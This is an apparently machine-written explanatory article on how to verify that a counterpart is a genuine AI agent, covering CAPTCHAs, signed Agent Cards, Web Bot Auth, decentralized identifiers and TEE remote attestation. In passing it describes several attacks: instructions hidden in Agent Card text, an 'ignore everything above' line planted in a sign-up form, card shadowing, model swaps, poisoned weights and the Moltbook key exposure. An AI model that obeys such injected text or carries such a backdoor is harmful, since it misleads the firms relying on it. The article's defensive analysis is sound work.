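# Verifying that a counterpart is a genuine AI agent: authentication, mutual attestation and their limits

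## What it means to verify that a counterpart is an AI agent

Programs built on language models now send email, open accounts and place orders with parties that have never dealt with them before. The counterpart, the party at the other end of such an exchange, may be an AI agent, a person or a simple automated program. Verifying a counterpart means finding out which of these it is, using only its messages and any proof it can supply.

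In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026), the security technologist and blogger Bruce Schneier reproduced two emails from different senders who each claimed to be an autonomous AI agent. The first, who signed as Tenner, claimed to be "an autonomous Claude instance, not a person operating one"; Claude is a language model made by Anthropic. Tenner said someone had supplied a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that sum into $10, under three rules: don't borrow the operator's identity, don't forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never claim to be human to anyone who sincerely asks. The second sender, agentatwork.xyz, reported a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. When a reader asked how autonomous these senders were and suggested that a person might be playing the part, Schneier replied,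 "Possibly. Both of them read like AI speak."

Schneier could have checked several things about the emails. Tenner linked to a ledger whose web address contains a server's IP address, and the email's delivery records would show whether it came from that server. The second sender offered a website for verification, and a confirmation there would tie the email to whoever controls the site. That sender had also published the survey tool, so anyone could repeat the count. These checks test where a message came from and whether its contents are true, but not whether an AI agent sent it. A person with a rented server and a chatbot subscription would pass all of them. That person could also paste in the chatbot's prose, so the writing style doesn't show that the sender is an agent either.

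An earlier case was resolved, though not by any check. In late February 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, received an email from a sender claiming to be Claude Sonnet, running as an autonomous agent with a persistent memory. At the time, as flyingpenguin's *Cambridge Philosopher Says Anthropic Sent Russell’s Teapot to His Inbox* objected, the only evidence for this was the sender's own statement. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, Alexander Yue, a student at Stanford, came forward as the builder most of a month later. Yue had written the agent in 306 lines of code and left it to decide for itself what to do. Yue's testimony is believable, but Yue could have stayed silent, and most recipients of such emails will never hear from the builder.

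### Agents, scripts and operators

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out through tools (a browser, a mail server, a payment account) and keeps track of earlier steps. Mihalcea (2026) similarly defines an agent as software that runs a cycle of perceiving, planning and acting, in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. The draft adds that the choice of model, the tools and the prompt can all change while the program file stays the same. A script follows fixed rules and contains no model that reasons about new text. For example, a program that reorders paper whenever the stock falls below ten boxes is a script, even if it sends many messages.

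*ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) restates the distinction in terms that an outsider could test. It describes each counterpart *e* by a vector c(*e*) = ⟨*x*, *r*, *s*⟩, whose entries are 1 or 0 depending on whether the counterpart can act, reason about natural language and retain information from one round of an exchange to the next. An agent scores ⟨1, 1, 1⟩. The paper-ordering script acts and remembers but does not reason, so it scores ⟨1, 0, 1⟩. A thin program that forwards text to a language model and returns the reply can reason but not act, and the paper classes it as a script too, which stretches the word somewhat. People have all three abilities, so the test can separate them from agents only by speed, and it counts an ability only if the counterpart shows it within a time limit.

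The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and controls its settings. A human-steered agent is one whose particular messages or actions a person dictates, edits or triggers. If the story is true, somebody set Tenner's $10 target and its three rules, but this alone does not mean that a person steered the email. The distinction blurs as instructions become more specific. Telling an agent to earn $10 sets a goal, but telling it to write to Schneier about sign-up forms comes close to dictating the email. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes a message to the Oxford researcher Toby Ord from a self-described AI agent and journalist, who added that a human operator reviews publication decisions. If so, a person influences the agent's articles but perhaps not its emails. Steering is therefore a property of individual messages, and the same agent can send some that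 are steered and some that are not.

### Four questions in one

"Is this an AI agent?" runs together four questions that need different evidence:

1. Who holds this key? (A key is the secret with which a counterpart signs its messages.)
2. Who answers for it?
3. What software is running?
4. Is an AI or a person choosing the messages?

Suppose a furniture maker receives an order for 200 chairs from a counterpart that claims to be a dealer's purchasing agent. The order is signed with the same key as last month's, which links the two orders to a common source, but that source could be anyone. If the dealer confirms by telephone that it will pay for orders signed with that key, the maker knows who will pay, but a clerk, a reordering script or a thief with a copy of the key may have placed the order. If the counterpart's machine instead proves that it has loaded a well-known agent program, the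 maker still can't rule out a clerk typing the messages into it. Anyone can download the program, and the dealer may never have heard of this copy. Even if the maker somehow learns that a model composes every message, the key may be stolen, the program may have been altered and the operator may be unknown.

Xu and colleagues also point out that one operator can enrol a person, a script and an agent and give all three identical access tokens, so a service that checks the tokens cannot tell them apart. Lars Kæraa Lücke's *Proposed Group* (2026), a proposal for a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) community group, separates what an agent is, who is responsible for it and what it may safely do. Even when these questions are answered, the party granting permission has to decide whether to grant it.

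### Keys, signatures and attestation

Most of the available checks use a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always produces the same hash, changing one character produces a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A verifier can therefore check whether two large programs are identical by comparing their hashes.

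A digital signature relies on a pair of keys, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone can have. The signature is a number computed from the message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with the matching private key and that the message hasn't been altered since. StrongDM, which sells a service of this kind, describes three steps for agents: the agent signs a message, the agent sends it with the signature, and the recipient looks up the agent's public key and verifies the signature. The recipient also needs to know whose key it is, because anyone can make a new pair in a moment. Tenner reported that a task market for AI agents had accepted a pair generated thirty seconds earlier. A certificate ties a public key to a name, such as a web domain, in a statement signed by an organisation that the recipient already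 trusts. It carries no information about the machine behind the name, and Mihalcea points out that a machine an intruder has taken over can still present a valid certificate.

An eavesdropper could record a signed message and send it again later. To prevent this, the checking side sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and asks for a signature over it. An old answer will contain the wrong number. Edge Network uses this challenge and response to sign up agents. The counterpart must first find a number which, hashed together with the nonce, gives a result that begins with a required count, *k*, of zero bits. This takes about 2^*k* attempts on average, so signing up many agents takes a lot of computation. The counterpart then signs a text made up of a fixed label, the nonce and its public key. Edge Network publishes these steps as a short piece of code. No step requires a model, so a person or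 an ordinary program could run the code, and completing it shows only that whoever ran it used some computing time and controls a key.

Remote attestation applies the same tools to the question of what software is running. Suitable hardware takes a hash of the program that a machine has loaded, known as the measurement, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The signed statement is a quote. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the IETF's general description of the method, assign the work to three roles:

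- The attester produces evidence about itself.
- The verifier compares this evidence with reference values, such as the hashes of approved programs, and with the manufacturer's endorsement of the hardware, and issues a result.
- The relying party reads the result and decides what to do, for instance whether to send confidential records.

Birkholz and colleagues use analogies to explain two ways of arranging the roles. In the first, a traveller gives documents to a passport office, receives a passport and presents it at any border. The traveller is the attester, the office is the verifier and the border desk is the relying party. In the second, a background check, the relying party takes the evidence from the applicant and passes it to the verifier. A single machine can also fill two of the roles. Every arrangement starts from keys that somebody has simply decided to trust. Birkholz and colleagues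 distinguish trust, which is a choice made about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system.

In these terms, Schneier was a relying party with no verifier and no evidence. An attestation quote from Tenner's server would not have helped much by itself, because the email didn't include the name of a program whose hash a verifier could look for.

### How the claim can be false

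A person can pose as an agent, perhaps to attract attention or sell something. One of Schneier's readers thought this was already common in cryptocurrency scams. Software built for agents does little to prevent it. For example, *No Agent’s Land* reports that people can post through agent accounts on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

A script can pose as an agent too, usually by claiming abilities it lacks. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, for example, an agent lists its abilities in a file called an Agent Card. Xu and colleagues observe that the protocol proves which web domain the card came from but doesn't require proof that the agent has the listed abilities.

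Agents also pose as people, and victims of this deception are easier to find. In *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, Poldrack (2026) describes an October 2026 exchange with a correspondent who wrote from a Gmail address under the name of the author David Epstein. Poldrack answered the first message in earnest and only later became fairly sure that no person was writing the replies.

A steered agent is harder to classify as a fraud, because an agent is actually involved. Nous Research calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a player hidden inside. Its example is Truth Terminal, an AI persona on the social network X whose operator copied the model's output and posted it by hand. The operator may have copied faithfully, but also held the account's password, so followers could not tell a faithful post from an invented one. Some services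 disclose that users can steer their agents. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for AGI Agent*, a directory entry for a shopping and productivity assistant, labels it an "intermediary", the term for bots that end users can control. The entry also gives the address of the keys that verify the bot's signatures, so a website can verify whose bot is calling but not whether a customer dictated the request.

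Lastly, one agent can pose as another. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* lists identity spoofing among the weaknesses that twenty researchers exposed in live agents over two weeks. A seller of agent services could also pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. The counterpart in such a case is a genuine AI agent, so it would pass a test for being one.

### When the answer matters

In ordinary trade, it mostly does not matter whether the counterpart is an AI agent. A furniture maker wants payment and somebody to pursue if the payment fails, and neither depends on whether a model or a clerk chose the chairs. When Kgomo received an unsolicited business proposal from a self-described agent, she asked whether a person or software had decided to make the approach, and who would take responsibility for the exchange. The second answer is useful even without the first. Rutgers University goes further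 in its teaching notes on bot detection, predicting that services will stop asking whether a visitor is human and instead ask whether it is authorised and accountable.

Xu and colleagues disagree, and call verifying entity type a foundational security requirement. They argue that an impostor in a network of agents could disrupt task delegation or feed in false information. But a genuine agent with a dishonest operator could do the same, and they accept that such an agent would pass their test. The case for knowing what the counterpart is therefore needs a narrower argument.

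One such ground is a venue meant for agents. A forum or task market that promises its members that everyone on it is an agent breaks that promise when it admits people, however they behave. Xu and colleagues found that none of the agent platforms they looked at had any mechanism for verifying users.

Research on how agents behave also depends on this verification, because a study that mistakes people's posts for agents' posts has measured the wrong population. How much this matters depends on the claim. *No Agent's Land* documents attacks that spread among agents on an open platform, and argues that they are dangerous whether an agent or a person delivers them, which seems right. The two emails to Schneier also differ in how much it matters who did the work. The survey of Lemmy's forms is correct or incorrect whoever carried it out. Tenner's main finding was that CAPTCHAs, blocked internet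 addresses and minimum account ages had stopped it at one site after another, while identity checks had stopped it "zero times in twenty hours". If a person was at the controls, that finding is weak evidence of what stops an agent, because a person could have solved the CAPTCHAs.

Some agreements depend on what code the counterpart is running. Mihalcea gives the example of a data clean room, where several organisations pool sensitive records for joint analysis but none may inspect the pooled records in raw form. Before sending any data, each organisation needs proof that the receiving machine is running the authorised analysis program and that the program is isolated from the machine's owner. A contract would let them sue after a leak but wouldn't prevent one. It hardly matters here whether the program is an AI or an ordinary script.

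### The original CAPTCHA

The older problem was verifying that a counterpart is human. Rutgers University traces it to 1997, when spammers were automatically submitting web addresses to AltaVista, an early search engine, to raise their rankings. Andrei Broder's team responded with images of distorted text that people could read but software could not. Three years later, a group at Carnegie Mellon University led by Luis von Ahn and Manuel Blum formally defined the idea and named it CAPTCHA, for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Their first version showed one distorted word from a list of 850. The test keeps machines out as long as some task remains easy for people and hard for computers.

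Such tasks became scarce. By 2014 Google's own systems could solve the distorted-text puzzles with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and in 2024 a team at ETH Zürich used publicly available software to solve every image puzzle in a later version. By then many sites had moved to scoring behaviour, such as mouse movements and click timing, but in 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent passed a check of that kind too.

A venue for AI agents has to turn away both people and scripts, so a task that any machine can do is not enough. Reverse CAPTCHAs start from the idea of inverting the original test, and set tasks that only a machine can finish in time. But the original only had to separate people from machines, which in 2000 were scripts. Existing defences also give an honest agent nowhere to declare itself. Tenner complained that it was refused in the same way whether it announced itself as an AI or said nothing.

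People and bots can get outside help with both kinds of test. Spammers' bots got past the original CAPTCHA by forwarding each puzzle to a low-paid worker and passing the answer back. A person who wants to pass for an agent can forward the task to a language model, which costs less than the worker and answers faster. The second of Schneier's correspondents found that the largest Lemmy site ends its application form with a line telling bots to ignore everything above and type the answer to 24+24. The line catches careless agents posing as people, but it would be no use for admitting only agents, since a person can answer it without a model's help.

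## Checking the counterpart's key and who answers for it

Suppose the order for 200 chairs comes from an agent that gives its home as dealer.example, a web domain the furniture maker has never dealt with. Before looking at any software, the maker can check whether the counterpart holds a particular key and whether somebody who can pay answers for that key. These checks take little effort, and most of the methods are older than language models.

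### A first contact, step by step

The maker begins with the counterpart's Agent Card, the self-description that agents publish under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every agent that accepts requests to have a card, usually at a fixed path on the agent's domain. The card is a short text file that must contain a name, a description, a version number, the addresses at which the agent takes requests and a list of skills. A signature and the name of the firm that provides the agent are optional. An agent that only sends requests doesn't need a card, so the maker may find none and have to ask for a public key directly.

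If the dealer has signed the card, the signature comes with a key identifier and often the web address of a key list. The maker downloads the list over an encrypted connection and finds the key. It then removes the signature from the card and puts the rest in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no extra spaces, because two programs can store the same card slightly differently and any difference would change the hash. The maker can then use the key to check the signature.

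Whoever writes the card also chooses the address of the key list. A fraudster can therefore copy the dealer's card, change the address for requests, sign the result with a new key and point to a list that contains that key, and the signature will verify. To prevent this, the maker has to check that the list is on the dealer's own domain, or use a key it obtained earlier. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) reports that the security firm Palo Alto Networks calls copying a card and changing its address "shadowing". Ghumare also warns that the descriptions in a card can contain instructions aimed at the model that reads them. Ordinary code should therefore run these checks before the maker's agent sees the card, and the agent should treat the text with suspicion even if the signature is valid.

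Anyone can download a signed card and present it, so to find out whether the counterpart holds the key now, the maker sends a nonce and asks for a signature over it. If the signature verifies, the counterpart either holds the private key or can reach someone who does. A2A leaves this step to the connection or to the login method that the card names. One permitted method is mutual TLS, in which each side answers a fresh challenge as the connection opens to prove that it holds a key. Another is an API key, in effect a long password that the caller sends with every request. It involves no challenge, so anyone who copies the key can use it.

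Next the maker checks that the key has not expired or been revoked, meaning cancelled early, for instance after a theft. Language models can't be relied on to catch expired or revoked keys by themselves. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated attacks between two organisations whose agents ran on five different models. When no code checked the dates, the models refused only 54 per cent of attacks that used an expired certificate. With a date check, all of these attacks failed. Refusing requests from a revoked partner organisation raised the share of such attacks that failed from 37 to 93 per cent. Nguyen and Husain did not test revoking a single agent, which is what a stolen agent key would require.

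The maker now has a working key and a domain. The domain's certificate shows that the card came from the server at dealer.example, so whoever controls that domain vouches for the key. The maker needs another source, such as a company register, an old invoice or a telephone call, to confirm that the domain belongs to the dealer with the showroom and the bank account.

### Ways of vouching for a key

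The main designs all use signatures in much the same way but differ in whom the relying party must trust to vouch for the key.

Large firms can already authenticate their own programs with SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), a standard for giving each running program, or workload, a short-lived certificate for use in mutual TLS. An authority inside the firm examines the program requesting a certificate, including where it is running, and issues one that names it. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines for use with agents. They rated only one entry, SPIFFE together with related IETF work, as available for production. A firm can use these certificates to tell apart thousands of copies of the same agent. However, Otsuka and colleagues point out that the certificates identify the container in which a program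 runs and do not guarantee what the program will do next.

The maker can accept such a certificate from the dealer only if it trusts the dealer's authority and already has that authority's public key. This suits departments of one firm, or firms with a contract, but not a stranger's first order. Nguyen and Husain extended the idea to a simulated federation of eight organisations, each with its own authority and none above the rest. Every member accepts certificates from the others, but an authority may vouch only for its own organisation's agents. Otherwise, an intruder who took over one member's authority could issue certificates in another member's name. In the simulation, such attacks failed 75 per cent of the time without any defence, and every time once the code enforced the rule.

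Web Bot Auth, by contrast, is meant for parties with no earlier arrangement. Many bots now identify themselves by a line of text called the User-Agent, which anyone can copy, or by published lists of internet addresses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that a bot's provider sign every web request. Each request carries a signature, a list of the parts it covers and the web address of a key list. The website fetches the key list, finds the key and checks the signature. It can then treat the address of the key list as the bot's identity and set limits or permissions for it. Because the identity is the address and not the key, websites will still recognise the bot if the provider replaces its keys.

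The website has to store each key together with the address it came from. If it stored only the key, an attacker could publish a key at their own address, wait for the website to store it, and then sign a request with that key while naming the dealer's address. The website would attribute the request to the dealer, who would have no way of noticing.

The signature must cover the website's name, but covering the rest of the request is mostly optional. If the dealer's agent signs only the name of the maker's site, anyone who sees the request, such as an intruder on a server that forwards it, can attach the same signature to an order for 2,000 chairs until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. To protect the quantity, the agent must also sign a hash of the order. The maker can also ask for a nonce, but the protocol doesn't require one.

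Meunier and Major say a valid signature proves only that somebody with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the message. It does not show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether it has permission to make the request. A missing signature does not show whether a request came from a person or a program. The protocol helps honest bots that want websites to recognise them, but it does not stop a badly behaved bot from abandoning its address and starting again at a new one.

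Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) are meant to work without domains or firms' own authorities. The owner creates a DID without a registrar, and it points to a public document that lists the owner's keys. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about a DID's holder, for example that it can use certain tools. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) applies both to agents and registers the DIDs on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Whoever sets up the agent keeps one pair of keys for changing the public document and gives the agent another pair for daily use, so a thief who breaks into the agent can sign messages but cannot take over its DID.

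When two agents meet, the verifier sends a nonce, and the other agent returns its credentials and the nonce under one signature. The verifier looks up the agent's key in the public document and checks the signature and the nonce. It then checks that each credential comes from an issuer on its own list of trusted issuers, carries a valid signature, names this agent as its subject and is within its validity dates. The procedure does not check whether credentials have been revoked.

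Xu, Liu and colleagues assume that issuers do their work correctly, although the paper's subtitle calls the design "trustless". This is a large assumption because the issuers do nearly all of the investigating. They confirm who created the agent, test its tools and run benchmarks on it. To check which model it uses, an issuer sends a fresh prompt and looks in the reply for a watermark, a hidden pattern built into that model's text. A person could pass this check by forwarding the prompt to the right model. The credentials are also useless to the maker if it trusts none of the issuers that the dealer used.

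| Design | Whom the relying party must trust | Use between strangers | After the theft of a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE with mutual TLS | The other firm's certificate authority | Only once they have exchanged the authorities' keys | The certificate soon expires |
| Web Bot Auth | The web's system of domains and certificates, and whoever controls the key list | Yes | The owner takes the key off the list, and each website stops accepting it when it next refreshes its copy |
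| AgentDID | The ledger, and the issuers on the relying party's own list | Yes, if they have a trusted issuer in common | The owner puts a new key in the public document |

For a first order, Web Bot Auth is probably the most useful of these to the furniture maker, because the maker can look up the domain by other means. SPIFFE would make more sense after a year of trading. AgentDID's credentials could add a third party's test of the agent, which a domain cannot provide, but somebody would have to run a testing service that both firms trusted.

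### How far the standards have got

A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to specification.website. Version 0.3 had introduced signatures on cards, and Ghumare explains that version 1.0 specified exactly how to make and check them. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now governs the protocol.

The IETF has published the general method for signing web requests as RFC 9421. Web Bot Auth, which applies that method to bots, is still a draft. The relevant IETF working group has adopted it and intends it for the standards track, and the version of 1 September 2026 expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it. AIMS, a more ambitious IETF document, combines existing standards into a full architecture for agent identity. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed it in April 2026, it was an individual submission with unfinished security sections.

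The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has made less progress. Otsuka and colleagues found that its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation. They also list an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began in February 2026. The W3C has standardised DIDs and verifiable credentials in general, but AgentDID is a research prototype. Xu, Liu and colleagues tried it on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, where operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar.

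Otsuka and colleagues conclude that authentication is the most mature part of the field and that no standard covers the whole life of an agent's identity. The largest gap is in proving that an agent acts for somebody else, especially when it passes work to other agents.

### Credentials that name a principal

A key on the dealer's domain shows a connection with the dealer, but not that this agent may spend the dealer's money. A delegation credential shows that authority. It is a signed statement in which a person or firm, the principal, authorizes an agent to do certain things.

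South and colleagues (2025) proposed building such credentials on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth lets someone give an application access to their calendar, for example, without handing over a password, and OpenID Connect adds a signed statement of who that person is. Nguyen and Husain summarise the proposal as letting the user grant the agent limited authority and withdraw it later, with a clear record of who is accountable.

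In the chair example, the dealer could sign a token with the following contents:

- The principal is the dealer.
- The agent is whoever signs with a given key.
- The agent may order furniture from this maker for up to €30,000.
- The authority ends on the last day of the month.

The maker checks the dealer's signature on the token, checks that the order is signed with the named key, and compares the price and date with the limits. If the order is for €40,000, the maker refuses it or calls the dealer.

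This is good evidence about who is liable. Suppose the agent misread the stock figures and the dealer never needed 200 chairs. The maker can produce the dealer's signed statement that the agent had authority to place orders of this size, and can pursue the dealer. Knowing that an AI placed the order would give the maker nobody to sue, because an agent has no legal personality, as Otsuka and colleagues note. The credential doesn't settle every dispute, however. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, and they observe that the EU's AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate, so a court would have to rely on more general law.

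The same credential is poor evidence of whether the counterpart is an AI agent, because the dealer decides who or what uses the key. A forum that admits only agents could ask firms to state in the credential that an AI agent holds the key. A firm with a reputation to lose might be reluctant to lie, but the forum would still be relying on the firm's word, because the cryptography would prove only that the firm made the statement.

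Delegation becomes harder when agents hire other agents. Suppose the dealer's agent asks a freight agent to arrange delivery. The freight agent should be authorised to book a lorry for perhaps €800, but not to buy chairs. Each step must narrow the permissions, and the last party in the chain must be able to check every step back to the dealer. OAuth handles a single step well. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a longer chain, so the haulier may have to accept the freight agent's account of the earlier steps.

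### When a person, a script and an agent hold the same token

Many agents don't have keys of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that put the share of organisations giving agents separate identities at 21.9 per cent and the share running them on shared API keys at 45.6 per cent. The rest let agents use human staff's credentials. An outsider cannot tell from such a credential whether the employee or the agent is using it, and the firm may struggle to tell from its own logs.

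A separate key for each agent would let the firm tell its agents apart but would not stop anyone from replacing the system that uses the key. In one of Nguyen and Husain's simulated attacks, someone swapped the agent's model for another. The key and certificate stayed the same, so the swap passed every identity check. None of these attacks failed until the simulation also checked which model was running.

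Signing an Agent Card also does not make its list of skills more reliable, since the agent's own provider writes the list. The signature protects the list from alteration by others, whether or not its claims are true. A dishonest agent can therefore attract work by listing skills it lacks. Xu, Liu and colleagues cite an analysis by Trustwave SpiderLabs, a security research group, in which a malicious agent that advertised itself well enough could win most of the tasks on offer without faking its identity. A relying party can protect itself by setting a small trial task or by asking for a credential from someone who has tested the agent.

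Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, shows the risk of relying on tokens alone. 404 Media reported in early 2026 that an open database let anyone take control of the site's agents and post whatever they liked. The hacker Jameson O'Reilly discovered the flaw, and the security company Wiz found it independently. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the code the site sent to every visitor contained a key to its database. This is normal for the database service Moltbook used, provided that the site's owner sets rules about which records each visitor may read, but Moltbook had not done so.

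Wiz used the key to request records and received the API keys of registered agents. Anyone with one of these keys could post and send messages as that agent, and even the best-known accounts on the site were exposed. Wiz also found that it could edit posts without any agent's key, and confirmed this by changing an existing one. Some private messages, which their senders had believed nobody else could read, contained keys for other services. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook fixed the last of the vulnerabilities at 01:00 the next morning. Someone other than the account's owner could have written or altered any post made before the fix.

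From the database, Wiz also counted about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million registered agents Moltbook advertised, or roughly 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how fast an owner could register agents, so someone could have registered millions with a few lines of code. The site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, and a person could post under an agent's name with a single ordinary web request.

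Wiz concluded from this that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", which the figures don't quite support. Every agent on the site was supposed to have a human owner, so finding 17,000 owners does not show that they dictated the posts. One owner could set up 88 agents and leave them all to run by themselves. Many of the 1.5 million registered accounts may also never have posted anything. Wiz did establish that the advertised number did not measure how many AI agents were taking part, and that nobody could have told from the site's tokens which posts came from a model.

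Signatures would have prevented some of this. If each agent had signed its posts with a private key that stayed on its own machine, Moltbook would have needed to store only the public keys. An intruder who copied those could not have used them to post as an agent, and readers who already held an agent's public key could have detected a rewritten post. But the owners would still have controlled the private keys, so a person who had registered an "agent" could have written its posts by hand and signed them with a valid key. None of the repairs that Wiz lists prevented people from writing an agent's posts either, because they did not change how the site admitted members.

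## Checking what software the counterpart runs

The furniture maker now has a working key, a domain and a dealer who will pay, but it still doesn't know what produced the order for 200 chairs. The dealer says its agent is release 4.2 of an open-source purchasing program, running on a rented cloud server. The maker can check this remotely if the server has a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can attest to what it has loaded.

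### Remote attestation, step by step

The maker first needs something to compare the evidence with. The program's publisher therefore releases the source code with exact build instructions, so that everyone who follows them gets an identical file. The maker builds release 4.2 and computes the measurement that the dealer's server ought to report. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The dealer's server loads the program into the TEE. The hardware hashes the program as it loads and stores the measurement where the program can't change it.
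2. The maker sends a nonce.
3. The program creates a pair of keys inside the TEE and gives the hardware the nonce and a hash of the new public key.
4. The hardware returns a quote, which contains the measurement, the firmware version, the nonce and the hash of the public key. It signs the quote with a key that the machine's owner cannot read.
5. The maker checks the quote. If it passes, the maker uses the new public key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

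The last step takes several checks, because the signing key comes with a certificate signed by another key, and so on up to a published root key. Intel publishes the root key for its own TEEs. Amazon's cloud division publishes the one for Nitro Enclaves, which were used in the experiments in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), so in that case the maker would be trusting the company that rents out the server. If the chain doesn't end at a known root, the quote may come from ordinary software that imitates a TEE.

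The maker refuses a machine that lacks the current firmware patches, even if everything else is in order, because old firmware may have known flaws that let the owner read or alter the protected program. It then compares the measurement with its own, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent and that the key hash matches the key on this connection. Mihalcea calls this link to the connection paramount, since without it a counterpart could relay a valid quote from somebody else's machine.

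A quote that passes shows that a genuine TEE loaded release 4.2 and that this program holds the key at the other end of the connection. The second conclusion depends on the program's code being public, because the hardware signs whatever key hash the program supplies. The maker can tell that the hash belongs to a key made inside the TEE only by reading that code.

### Processors and graphics chips

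TEEs differ in how much they enclose. Intel's older design, SGX, protects a chosen part of an application, such as the code that holds an agent's passwords. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. An operator can move an existing agent into one with few changes, but the protected area then includes the operating system, and a flaw anywhere in it could undermine the agent. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends SGX for small sensitive components and TDX or SEV-SNP for complete agents.

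Large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and a TEE in the main processor does not cover the GPU's memory. A cloud company could therefore read or change the model's weights and the conversation while the processor's quote still looked valid. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode that protects against this. The main processor encrypts data before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which this mode reduced throughput by 4 to 8 per cent. The H100 can't attest to the whole system by itself, so a checker needs linked evidence from both chips. One way to link the evidence is to put a hash of the GPU's report into the processor's quote.

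The maker can't assume that a stranger's server supports any of this. In a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders by the market research firm IDC, 18 per cent had confidential computing in production and 57 per cent were piloting or testing it.

### A measurement policy for the dealer's agent

A quote contains hashes, and somebody has to decide which hashes are acceptable. If the dealer runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own GPU, the maker's policy might look like this:

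| Evidence | What the maker accepts | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chains | Chains that end at AMD's and NVIDIA's published root keys | Software is imitating the hardware |
| Firmware and settings | Current patches, debugging off, GPU in confidential mode | The server's owner can look inside |
| Agent program | The hash of release 4.1 or 4.2 | Somebody has changed the code |
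| Model weights | The hash of one named model | A different or altered model is running |
| System prompt and tool list | The hash of a file the dealer has shown the maker | The agent has new instructions or tools |
| Nonce and key | The values from this connection | The quote is old or comes from another machine |

Suppose everything matches except the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any message. The dealer may have corrected a spelling mistake or told the agent to ignore the maker's terms of sale. The maker can't tell which from the hash, so it has to ask for the new prompt and read it. If the dealer treats its prompt as a trade secret, the maker can only check that it hasn't changed since last time, or rely on an auditor who has seen it.

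The policy also has to match what the hardware measured. Many programs read their prompt from a disk or database after they start, and the initial measurement doesn't include files loaded later. The attested program must hash those files itself and add the hashes to its evidence. Otherwise, the agent could receive new instructions and the quote would stay the same.

### What no measurement covers

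The maker can therefore obtain hashes of the agent's code, model weights, prompt, tool list and permissions. It can't obtain a hash of the emails and web pages that the agent will read next week, although these may affect the agent's behaviour as much as its prompt does. The quote also doesn't cover outside tools. If the dealer's agent queries a price-comparison service for oak chair prices, the quote covers the code that sends the query but not the service that answers it. The service could run in a TEE and attest to its own software, but Forough and colleagues point out that an attested tool can still return false or harmful answers.

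A matching hash also doesn't show that the original model was trustworthy. Somebody may have poisoned it during training, for example by teaching it to favour one supplier whenever a certain phrase appears. The hash of the poisoned weights will still match, and the TEE will run them unaltered.

Mihalcea notes that evidence from the start of a connection reflects only the state at that moment, and the agent's tools or permissions may change while the connection stays open. Asking for new quotes more often shortens the time a change can go unnoticed but can't eliminate it, because a change can always come just after a check. The draft therefore requires fresh evidence immediately before any high-impact operation, such as a payment. The maker could likewise ask for a quote when the order arrives rather than rely on one from that morning.

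Even an unchanged agent can behave unexpectedly, since a language model's output varies from run to run. An attested rule that ordinary code enforces can give the maker more assurance about future conduct. If the measured software blocks every payment above €30,000, the limit holds whatever the model writes, provided the code has no bugs.

### Attesting several agents on one machine

The dealer might run its purchasing agent alongside a freight agent and an accounts agent. Giving each its own protected virtual machine is slow, because each machine takes about 18 seconds to start and then needs a full attestation. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that puts many agents into a single protected virtual machine built on AMD's SEV-SNP and an H100.

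Omega relies on privilege levels that AMD's hardware enforces inside the virtual machine. A small monitor runs at the highest level and measures the other software as it starts. An orchestrator at the level below launches agents, passes messages between them and checks every tool call against a policy. The agents and the language model run at the lowest level, where they cannot access the software above them or each other's memory.

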